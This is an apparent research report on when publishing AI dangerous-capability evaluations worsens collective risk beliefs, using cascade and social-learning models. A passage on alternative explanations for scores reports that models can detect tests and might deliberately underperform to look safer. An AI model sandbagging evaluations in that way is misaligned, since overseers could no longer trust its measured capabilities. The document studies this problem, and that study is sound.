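# When publishing a capability evaluation makes collective beliefs about risk less accurate

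## What a capability evaluation shows, and how a group's beliefs can get worse

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a virus in a laboratory. AI developers, government institutes and non-profit organisations run these tests and publish many of the results. Companies and governments rely partly on them when making decisions about releasing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, calls these decisions "highly consequential". A few results also shape what experts and officials believe about how dangerous AI is.

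Publishing a capability evaluation should usually make a group's beliefs about risk more accurate. This report examines when it instead leaves the group further from the truth than it would have been without the result. The group can end up either too alarmed or too reassured.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a single rational agent should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) lays out the proof. Suppose someone must choose between several actions without knowing which hypothesis is true. If she chooses before seeing the result of an experiment, she has to pick the one action that looks best on average across all the possible results. If she looks first, she can pick the best action for the result she sees, and her original choice is still available. So looking cannot lower her expected payoff, provided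 that it is free and her beliefs and preferences are coherent. She can still be unlucky, because a sound experiment sometimes gives a misleading result.

But the theorem applies to one person's beliefs, and a group's evidence is spread across many people. A virologist has watched students ruin cell cultures, and a security engineer has read incident logs that nobody outside her firm will see. If both shift their estimates towards the same published number, those estimates convey less of what each of them knew separately. The extreme case is an information cascade, in which people follow a public signal or each other regardless of their own evidence.

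Economists have debated a closely related problem. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to respond to the facts and also to act in step with one another. More public information always raises welfare in their model if people have no useful private information, but can raise or lower it if they do. Svensson's reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that the same model supports transparency, since "except in very special circumstances, more public information is good." Welfare in that model is not the same as accuracy, but it still seems right to assume that publication normally helps and to look for the exceptions.

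### The kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of capability evaluation is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. *FUSE* (2026) proposes combining such tests into one profile. It lists WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, and GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions that can serve as a proxy for that knowledge.

In an agent task, a model uses the tools it is given to work towards a goal. One example is The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts how many of them a model completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on it. The non-profit METR tests agents on realistic tasks that they must carry out on their own.

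A trial with human participants measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory, and about half of the novices could use AI models.

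In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they get. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), experts rated conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Between 19% and 69% of the conversations reached the level of expert instruction, depending on the domain.

Developers publish most of their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Institutes, non-profits and academics publish papers and web reports. Some capabilities get little or no coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large human trials can take months while new models appear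 from week to week, and proposes predicting uplift from benchmark scores between trials. The public record therefore holds many benchmark scores and few trials, so a single trial can strongly influence beliefs about risk.

### From a score to a statement about risk

Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of virology troubleshooting. A reader who concludes that the model makes a man-made epidemic more likely has made four inferences on the way:

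1. The score reflects a real ability, one that holds up outside the test.
2. That ability helps a real attacker, who gets further with the model than with a search engine and a textbook.
3. Somebody who wants to cause harm actually tries, and tries this route.
4. The attempt gets past the defences, which include the model's own safeguards, suppliers who screen orders, and the police.

Evaluators often acknowledge this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* warns that exceeding a threshold does not mean a model has been part of an executable plan or a real attempt, and that the model may not even be available without safeguards. Developers' policies tend to stop at the second inference. Many set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that depends on whether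 the model gives a non-expert "material uplift", but the policy does not define how much uplift is material.

Some researchers try to quantify the whole chain from test score to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful event into parameters and uses benchmark results to estimate how much AI changes each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. It links the BountyBench benchmark to the execution of an attack and the number of attempts each criminal can make, and the Cybench benchmark to the size of the ransom, though the paper acknowledges that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Its inputs come from experts simulated by language models, and its lowest and highest estimates of total risk with a state-of-the-art model differ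 by a factor of about 200. This range gives a fair idea of how uncertain it is to infer losses from a test score, but most readers of a score never see that uncertainty stated.

### What else could explain the result

Even the first inference is less secure than it looks, because a single result usually has several explanations.

A model can score high on a test because it has memorised the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for this by showing models a few solved examples and one question from a public test, then letting them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the test's next questions in order, with their answers, and in one case copied a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about a third of GPQA. When leaked items earned no credit, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to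 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. The lower score doesn't measure its true ability either, because it might well be able to solve some of the problems it memorised. Models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points, so leakage needs to be checked for each model rather than assumed.

A score can also be misleading because the grader is broken. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without a known shortcut in five cases. The shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, and where it added 1.00, an empty submission earned full marks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found faults in how seven of ten benchmarks judged success.

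Grading faults can also push scores down. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cyber security benchmarks and found that one cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so its output was cut off before it reached an answer. Fixing the fault raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of software problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions.

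A sound test can also be a poor proxy for what people worry about. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer, and access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues picked models that did well on biology benchmarks and tested whether they helped novices do physical laboratory work. Access to the models did not significantly improve completion of the core sequence of tasks. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things, but someone who read only the computer-based study could easily have expected the models to help in the laboratory too.

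One innocent explanation for a low score is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers put too little effort into getting the model's best performance. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, than published tests normally allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they hit the limit, so even the larger budget gave only a lower bound on their ability. But on a medical benchmark and a software benchmark, the extra budget added only about 0.3 points.

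A model may also recognise the test and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A model that detects a test might deliberately underperform, which makes it look safer, or misbehave because nothing real is at stake, which makes it look worse. It is less clear how much this ability affects models' behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

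Finally, any result may be sampling noise. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 without it. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal, and two more would have reversed their order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) quotes it as finding that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

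### How individuals can improve while the group gets worse

People who know different things will favour different explanations of the same score, so their estimates of the risk will differ. The spread of those estimates has an exact relation to how wrong the group is.

Collective accuracy means how close a group's combined estimate, here the plain average, comes to the truth. Write $\theta$ for the true value, $x_i$ for each of $n$ people's estimates and $\bar{x}$ for their average. Then

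$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 .$$

The squared error of the group average equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates, which measures their spread. To show this, we write each person's error as the difference between their estimate and the group average plus the difference between the group average and the truth, then square and average over people. The cross term vanishes because differences from an average sum to zero.

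Suppose five experts estimate how many percentage points a model adds to a novice's chance of completing some hazardous procedure. The true answer is 12. The experts then revise their estimates after a prominent study appears. The table gives their first estimates and two possible sets of revised ones.

| | Estimates | Average individual error | Variance | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | 36 | 32 | 4 |
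| After a misleading result | 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 | 25.8 | 0.8 | 25 |
| After an accurate result | 11, 11, 12, 13, 13 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The misleading result lowers the average individual error from 36 to 25.8 but raises the group's error from 4 to 25. If the experts keep their order, the two who started furthest out, at 2 and 18, become much more accurate, while the two who started closest, at 10 and 14, become less accurate. The group's error rises because the experts' mistakes, which lay on both sides of the truth and mostly cancelled before publication, now all lie on the same side. An official who surveyed the five would find close agreement around 7 and could easily conclude that they know the answer.

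In this example the group becomes too relaxed. If we reflect every estimate around 12, the experts start at 22, 18, 14, 10 and 6 and end between 16 and 18. The errors are the same size, but the group becomes too alarmed.

After estimates converge, the group's accuracy depends on where they ended up. In the bottom row, the spread shrinks just as much and the group error vanishes, so disagreement is not valuable in itself. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the identity guarantees only that the group average does no worse than the average individual. More spread therefore would not necessarily make a group more accurate.

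Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, restate the identity in terms of changes, so that the change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. In the misleading case that is −10.2 = 21 − 31.2. So whenever people's estimates become more alike, average individual error falls more, or rises less, than group error. They reanalysed 2,236 experimental trials in which people saw or discussed one another's estimates, and the variance fell in 90% of them. The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) describes a website where users forecast company earnings. Seeing other people's forecasts made individual users more accurate, but the crowd's average then beat Wall Street's about 57% of the time, compared with 64% when users couldn't see other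 forecasts.

If each expert advises a separate laboratory, average individual error matters more, and by that measure even the misleading study helped somewhat. Collective accuracy matters more when a government acts on the experts' combined view.

If a group is wrong after a publication, that doesn't show the publication made its beliefs worse, since the group may have been just as wrong before. We have to compare its beliefs with what the same people would have believed if nobody had published the result, or if the evaluators had published it in a different form. Comparing forms is often more practical. "No significant uplift" and "4 of 77 against 5 of 76, with a ratio anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62" report the same trial, but a reader with contrary evidence has much more reason to keep relying on it after reading the second.

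## How one public result can stop a group from learning

To tell whether publishing a result made a group's beliefs less accurate, we need some idea of what its members would have learned from one another without it. Economists have a simple model of this kind of learning, in which people who reason correctly can all settle on the wrong answer by watching each other's choices. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed this.

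Banerjee gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. She goes to A. The next person can work out what her tip was, and it cancels his own, so he relies on the 51% chance and goes to A as well. He would have gone there whatever his tip, so the person behind him learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position he was in. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

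The 51% is very weak public information, but it still decides the outcome because it sways someone whose choice would otherwise have revealed what he knew.

### Experts who judge in turn

We can quantify this using the model in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's paper. Suppose the question is whether a new AI model would substantially help a novice to make a dangerous virus, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start. Experts give their verdicts one at a time. Each has a private signal, which is evidence only she can see, and it points to the right answer with probability $p$, which we set to 0.7. Errors in the signals are independent. Each expert sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and wants only to get her own verdict right.

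Ana goes first and follows her evidence, so Ben can infer her evidence from her verdict. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose that Ana and Ben have both said yes, and it is Chloe's turn. If the true answer is yes, the probability of two yeses is $p(1+p)/2$, or 0.595, because Ana's evidence has to be right, and either Ben's evidence is right too or his coin lands on yes. If the true answer is no, the probability is $(1-p)(2-p)/2$, or 0.195. So the two verdicts favour yes by about 3.05 to 1. Chloe's own evidence favours the answer it points to by only 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Even if it points to no, she should still think yes is 57% likely, so she says yes.

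She would have said yes with either kind of evidence, so her verdict adds nothing to what Ana and Ben had already revealed. The fourth expert and everyone after that face the same choice that she did. This is an information cascade, and it lasts forever unless something from outside disturbs it.

If Ana and Ben disagree, their verdicts cancel and Chloe starts afresh, with the fourth expert in Ben's position. This goes on until a pair agrees. Each pair starts a correct cascade with probability $p(p+1)/2$ and no cascade with probability $p(1-p)$, which gives

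$$P(\text{correct cascade}) \;=\; \frac{p(p+1)/2}{1-p(1-p)} \;=\; \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)} .$$

At $p = 0.7$ this comes to 0.753. Cascades also start early. The chance that ten experts give their verdicts without starting one is about 1 in 2,500.

If 15 experts instead shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right about 95% of the time. When they speak in sequence, most of that evidence is never shared, so an expert who speaks late is right about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 70% she would manage alone.

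### Adding a public report

Now suppose an institute publishes a test result before Ana speaks, and its conclusion is right with probability 0.71, so it is slightly better evidence than any one expert has.

If the report points to yes and Ana's evidence points to no, the report's odds of 2.45 to 1 outweigh her 2.33 to 1, and she says yes. Ben learns nothing from her verdict, so he follows the report too, as does everyone after him. The cascade starts with the first expert, and the experts never learn each other's private evidence.

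| | Accuracy with no report | Accuracy with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| Third and fourth experts | 0.742 | 0.710 |
| Fifth and sixth experts | 0.751 | 0.710 |
| Experts far down the line | 0.753 | 0.710 |

Ana and Ben each become one percentage point more accurate. Every later expert becomes less accurate, and average accuracy falls in any group of three or more. The group is now wrong 29% of the time instead of about 25%. These errors are as likely to be false alarms as false reassurance, because the example treats yes and no alike.

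In this example, a report with an accuracy above 0.70 outweighs each expert's own judgment, so everyone follows it and the group is exactly as accurate as the report. Without the report, experts far down the line would reach an accuracy of 0.753 by learning from one another. A report with an accuracy between 0.70 and 0.753 therefore makes them less accurate, while one above 0.753 makes them more accurate. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the three decades of work that followed, describes the same effect and adds that a sufficiently accurate early report improves the outcome.

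A slightly less accurate report would have left the group much more accurate. If the report's accuracy were 0.69, Ana's own evidence would outweigh it when the two conflicted, so others could still infer her evidence from her verdict. The report would only decide cases in which an expert would otherwise have tossed a coin. Long-run accuracy would then be about 0.804, well above the 0.753 with no report. Raising the report's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.71 therefore lowers the group's long-run accuracy by more than nine percentage points.

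The exact range of harmful reports depends on a seemingly minor assumption about how experts break ties. Zhang (2023), in *Does Public Information Help Social Learning*, assumes that an expert whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin. Verdicts then reveal more, and long-run accuracy without a report rises from 0.753 to 0.845. As a result, almost any early report with an accuracy below 0.845 does harm, including the 0.69 report that helped before. Zhang proves that in this version a public signal less accurate than people's private ones is never worth releasing. We therefore shouldn't read much into the specific figure of 0.753. The model does show that the harmful reports are the mediocre ones, and that how mediocre they have to be depends on how well the group would have learned without them.

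In the coin-tossing version, accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.753, about 20 percentage points, when the experts can't see one another's evidence. The report lowers it by another four points. Most of the loss therefore comes from experts seeing verdicts without reasons, a problem the report makes somewhat worse.

A report can do harm even if nobody follows it blindly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch gave an example in which private evidence is weak, middling or strong, and a public signal is right just 51% of the time. Without the signal, the first person rejects an option only if his evidence is weak, so a rejection is informative. If the public signal is unfavourable, he also rejects the option when his evidence is middling, and the second person can't tell which of the two he had. Her expected gain falls by about a quarter, from 0.0425 to 0.0311, even though she has the extra signal herself.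 The three researchers suggested that health authorities who rush out sketchy findings, such as the early ones on oat bran and fish oil, might do more harm than good. They expected compelling evidence, such as the evidence on smoking, to benefit everyone.

Delaying publication can avoid some of this harm. Zhang shows that, with two possible answers, releasing a signal later never lowers the accuracy that the group eventually reaches. A public signal can crowd out an expert's own evidence before a cascade starts, but once it has started, experts are already ignoring their own evidence. Delay leaves the early experts without the signal, however, and Zhang points out that it would be absurd to withhold a perfect one. With three possible answers, a delayed signal can also come too late to make the group reconsider an option that everyone has already dismissed.

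As a remedy, Banerjee suggests keeping the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice, which would not delay the report itself. If 15 experts gave their verdicts separately and the organiser then revealed all of them, the sixteenth could be right about 95% of the time. The drawback is that each of the 15 would be right only 70% of the time.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

A cascade can involve thousands of people and still rest on very little evidence. After Ana and Ben have both said yes, the odds are about 3 to 1. They are still 3 to 1 after another thousand experts have said yes, because those verdicts add no new information. Everyone in the model knows this, but an outsider who mistook 20 matching verdicts for 20 independent pieces of evidence would put the odds at more than 20 million to 1.

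This makes cascades fragile. A new report that points to no, even if it is right only 57% of the time, lowers the odds enough for the next expert to go by her own evidence again. In general, according to the original paper, public news weaker than one person's private evidence can break a cascade of any length. In Zhang's version, the news must be at least as accurate as one expert's evidence, which is still very little compared with the apparent weight of a thousand verdicts. The cascade that formed around the 0.71 report is even more fragile, since a contrary report with an accuracy of 0.52 would break it.

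Repeated public news makes a group much more likely to settle on the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public signals that arrive at random, each as accurate as one person's private evidence. When that accuracy is 0.75, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if there is no public news, 0.86 with an average of one release per thousand people, and 0.98 with an average of ten. Within this model, further publications usually correct the effect of a misleading one, provided that their errors are independent.

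People may also reconsider because they suspect the facts have changed. In another example from the same paper, each person's evidence is right 90% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that the right answer changes after the first 100 people have chosen. The next person can no longer rely on the cascade, so she goes back to her own evidence. The chance that the group reverses its behaviour is more than 9%, nearly twice the chance that the right answer changed.

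### Graded judgements

Cascades depend on verdicts being coarse, such as a yes or no rather than a probability. Ana's and Ben's verdicts led Chloe to think yes was 75% likely, and her own evidence lowered that to 57%. That is a considerable drop, but she still answered yes, so the others couldn't see it.

Suppose the experts state probabilities instead. With the 0.71 report pointing to yes, Ana says 85% if her own evidence agrees and 51% if it doesn't, so Ben can tell which it was. He adds his own evidence and states a new probability, from which the next expert can infer his evidence in the same way. The fifteenth expert's probability therefore reflects the report and all 15 pieces of private evidence, so a report of any accuracy can only help her.

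A scale with a few steps may not be enough, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in the survey, let people choose from evenly spaced answers between 0 and 1 and penalised them by the square of their distance from the truth. With three possible answers and private evidence that is right 70% of the time, the first person picks the middle answer whatever her evidence, because a 70% belief is closer to 0.5 than to 1. Others learn nothing from her answer, so they all pick the middle too. The root mean squared error is 0.5, compared with about 0.39 for two possible answers and less than 0.2 for five. But if private evidence is right only 51% of the time, even 49 possible answers do no better than three. A panel rating a risk as low, medium or high could therefore get stuck on "medium" almost regardless of its members' evidence.

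Fine-grained choices prevent herding only if people are also rewarded for being nearly right. In Banerjee's main model, people can choose any point on a line, but only those who choose the one correct point are rewarded. Someone whose evidence differs slightly from a predecessor's choice gains nothing by adjusting that choice a little towards her own evidence, so she copies it exactly, and herds still form.

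Even when graded judgements preserve everyone's evidence, a reader has to know how to extract it. Suppose five experts each estimate some quantity, such as how much a model raises a novice's chance of success, and each has an independent error with a variance of 1. The average of their estimates has an expected squared error of 0.2. A public report then appears with an independent error of the same variance, and each expert sensibly gives it the same weight as her own evidence. Each expert's expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. But an official who averages the five estimates now gets an expected squared error of 0.3 instead of 0.2, because the report makes up half of that average even though it is only one of six equally good pieces of evidence. Someone who knew how the experts had used the report could subtract it from their estimates, weigh all six pieces equally and reduce the error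 to about 0.17.

The average can be expected to get worse in this example even though nobody herds or makes a mistake. Unlike in the earlier table of five experts, this doesn't require a misleading report.

### Learning that goes on in private

People learn from conversations and local experience as well as from public statements. Amador and Weill (2012), in *Learning from private and public observations of othersʼ actions*, model a large population in which people learn from one another's actions. If they learn from these actions only through a public channel, such as market prices, an early release of public information increases their total knowledge at every later date. If they also learn privately, through local interactions, more public information at the start leaves them knowing less in the long run.

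This probably happens because private learning builds on earlier private learning. People act on what they have learned locally, and those around them learn from their actions. An early public release makes everyone rely on the same information, so their actions reveal less, and each round of private learning adds less to the next. In the public-only case, there is no growing stock of private knowledge to disrupt.

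Amador and Weill measure knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of people's errors. The shortfall in precision caused by the public release grows roughly with the logarithm of time. It never stops growing, but it slows down, so the loss added between periods 100 and 1,000 is only about as large as the loss added between periods 10 and 100. The release lowers welfare if people care enough about the distant future. Otherwise, the early gain can outweigh the later loss.

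Amador and Weill reached related results in two other papers. *Learning from Private and Public Observation of Other's Actions* (2006), an earlier version, found that people still converge on the truth, but more slowly, and that learning works best if people "strive to be different", with some reward for acting unlike the average. *Learning from Prices* (2008) found that a public release can make prices so much less informative that people end up more uncertain about the state of the economy than before.

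### When some people share a source

So far we have assumed that everyone knows which evidence is public. In practice, an outsider often can't tell whether an expert's verdict rests on her own work or on a published test that many of her colleagues have also read. Wang (2026) studies this problem in *AI in Information Cascades*, using the example of analysts who consult the same AI system, but the mathematics applies to any common source.

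In Wang's model, some people see one shared signal and the rest have independent evidence. Everyone observes the verdicts, but nobody knows which kind of evidence each person used. When several people repeat the shared signal, their matching verdicts encourage others to agree. But the others know that these verdicts might all come from one signal, so they trust them less and keep using their own evidence for longer.

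Suppose first that the shared signal is less accurate than independent evidence. Its users start following the crowd before they have revealed what the signal was. If more than half of the people use it, wrong cascades become more likely than in the original model. If only a few do, they can help by making everyone else a bit more sceptical of agreement, but only when undecided people toss coins. If undecided people follow their own evidence instead, the shared signal does harm at any level of use.

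When the shared signal is very accurate, the group ends up wrong whenever the signal is wrong. If independent evidence has an accuracy of 0.7, this happens once the signal's accuracy exceeds 0.845, which is also Zhang's figure for long-run accuracy without a report. Above that threshold, the number of people who use the signal affects only how fast the group reaches its final verdict.

Between these cases, improving the signal can make the group do worse. When a tenth of people use the signal, Wang finds two points at which a small increase in its accuracy makes wrong cascades suddenly more likely, by 2.9 and 3.8 percentage points. The signal's accuracy then has to rise by another 4.7 and 3.8 points, respectively, before wrong cascades are as rare as they were before the jump. This pattern resembles the step from 0.69 to 0.71 in the earlier example, even though most people here never see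 the shared signal.

### When people want to agree

The experts in these models care only about being right, whereas the people in Morris and Shin's model also want to match one another. Morris and Shin note that in both cases valuable private information is lost because of noisy public information, but through very different mechanisms.

Each person puts a weight of $r$, between 0 and 1, on matching and the rest on being close to the truth. Write $\alpha$ for the precision of the public signal and $\beta$ for the precision of each private one. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In equilibrium people give it

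$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-r)\beta},$$

which is more. If the two signals are equally precise and $r$ is 3/4, the public signal gets a weight of 80% instead of 50%. People lean on it because everyone else has seen it too, which makes it a good guide to what everyone else will do. Any error in it then affects the whole population.

Morris and Shin measure welfare by the average distance between people's actions and the truth. The table shows the expected squared distance for $r = 3/4$ and private signals with a precision of 1.

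| Precision of the public signal | Expected squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| None published | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |

Svensson defends transparency by arguing that the harmful range is narrow. Making the public signal more precise lowers welfare only if $\alpha/\beta$ is below $(2r-1)(1-r)$. This expression is positive only if people care more about matching each other than about the truth. It is never more than 1/8, so the public signal must be at least eight times as noisy as what a single person knows for extra precision to do harm. Publication looks less favourable when compared with silence, as the table shows, but a public signal as precise as a private one is always better than no signal. Since central banks put far more resources into economic data than any private person does, Svensson thought they would easily meet this condition.

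In a reply written with Hui Tong, Morris and Shin called his comment an important contribution and acknowledged that it opened a debate about how large the effect is. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) later found that the case against publication becomes considerably stronger if the central bank also acts on the economy directly. An AI developer is in a somewhat similar position if it publishes a test and also adds safeguards because of it.

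Svensson's argument seems largely right for AI evaluations too, because a well-run test of a new model is unlikely to be eight times as noisy as one outsider's impression of it. But he measures average individual error, which can fall while the error of the group's average rises. His argument also doesn't cover cascades, in which a public signal can do harm even when it is more accurate than anyone's private evidence.

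### How well the models fit AI evaluation

The experts are academics, staff at AI companies, officials and professional forecasters, and they hold private evidence, including unpublished tests. They often see each other's conclusions without the reasons, because companies and governments keep some of the reasons confidential. Some decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a developer treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold. The most visible public signal also tends to come first, in a system card published on the day of release, before most outsiders have used the model. By contrast, according to the Talmud (cited in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues), judges on the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the most respected opinion couldn't sway the others.

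The biggest difference from the models is that real evaluation reports usually give reasons, whereas a public signal in the models is only a verdict with a known accuracy. A virologist can read in a report that the testers asked a model written questions and never had anyone culture a virus, so she knows which part of her own evidence the result doesn't bear on. Experts also explain their reasoning to one another, and each explanation moves the group's accuracy from the cascade's 0.753 towards the 0.95 of pooled evidence.

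In the models each person speaks only once, while real experts can change their minds, give probabilities, argue, and look again when a new test appears. New AI models also arrive so often that the right answer keeps changing, which should send people back to their own evidence. Someone might even have decisive evidence, such as a log of an AI model breaking into a real company. According to the survey, if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, people eventually settle on the truth, though it can take a very long time. A permanent, complete cascade among AI experts is therefore unlikely, but it is more plausible that people would lean too much on one result for some months, which would be a temporary, partial cascade. Experiments are needed to test whether people herd like this at all.

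Groups of AI experts also have less accuracy to lose than the models imply. In the models, each expert's private evidence is independent, but many AI experts read the same papers and use the same few systems. If their errors overlap, pooling 15 opinions gives much less than 95% accuracy, so the group loses less by following a decent public report instead.

One unrealistic assumption, however, makes the cascade model understate the damage. The model assumes that everyone knows how accurate the public report is, so people follow it only if it is better than their own evidence. Suppose instead that the experts believe a report is right 80% of the time when it is right only 60% of the time. They all follow it, so the group is right 60% of the time, although each expert would have been right 70% of the time alone. A report that people overrate can therefore do harm at any accuracy below 75.3%.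 Test scores can mislead in many ways, so readers could easily overrate one by this much.

Experts may be just as unsure about the quality of one another's evidence. Chen (2026), in *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity*, studies people who don't know how good others' evidence is and who choose the option with the best worst case. With enough of this uncertainty, cascades almost always form, whatever the evidence is like. Even a little can lead people to herd on the wrong answer where arbitrarily strong private evidence would otherwise lead them to the truth.

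## How an early result can end research into the alternatives

In the cascade models, every expert already has some evidence, and the group loses that evidence because the experts' verdicts don't reveal it. But researchers also choose which evidence to gather. If an early result convinces them that a question is settled, they may never run the tests that would have shown they were wrong.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, studies this problem using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, medical researchers choose between an old treatment with a well-known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each researcher uses the treatment she thinks is better. Because the old treatment's success rate is already known, researchers learn only from using the new one, and those results are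 noisy. Each researcher updates her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, then chooses again. If everyone goes back to the old treatment, they get no more data about the new one, so they keep using the old one even if it is worse.

### An unlucky start

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A to D. C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so they test it, while A and B use the old one. The new treatment really is better, but by chance both tests point slightly against it. Each result is 40% likely if the new treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

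| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only her own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 (ran no test) |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 (ran no test) |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

After sharing their results, all four think the old treatment is probably better and abandon the new one for good. Nobody has reasoned badly, and the bad luck isn't extraordinary, since two such results have a 16% chance of occurring together. If D hadn't heard about C's result, she would have run another test, which would have had a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment and bringing her back to 0.66.

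The group can settle permanently on the worse treatment only by wrongly giving up the one that needs testing. If the old treatment is better, the group always finds out eventually. In AI evaluation, the same mistake could cause false reassurance or false alarm. Researchers might stop looking for ways a model helps an attacker after a reassuring result, or stop checking whether the model had memorised the answers after an alarming one.

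### Why less communication can help

Zollman simulated groups of different sizes 10,000 times each, with random starting beliefs. He compared a ring, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. The ring found the better treatment more often, but the complete network found it much faster. With ten researchers, and success rates of 50.1% for the new treatment and 50% for the old one, the ring found the better treatment about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%.

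He then tried every possible network of three to six people. Among the networks of six, success rates ran from just over 80% to just under 90%, and the average time to success ran from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. The most accurate networks had few links and the fastest had many. In the complete network, four times as many people switched treatments after a disappointing round as in the most accurate network. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was also almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later.

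A prominent evaluation is a little like what Bala and Goyal called a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone can see. They showed that an infinitely long line of researchers who see only their neighbours' results always reaches the truth, but that adding a royal family makes permanent error possible. Zollman tested a small ring of researchers with one member whose results were more widely visible. It did worse than a plain ring but better than a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. He concluded that the number of links causes the harm, rather than anyone's central position. This suggests that one famous institute is less of a problem than a field in which everyone reads everything.

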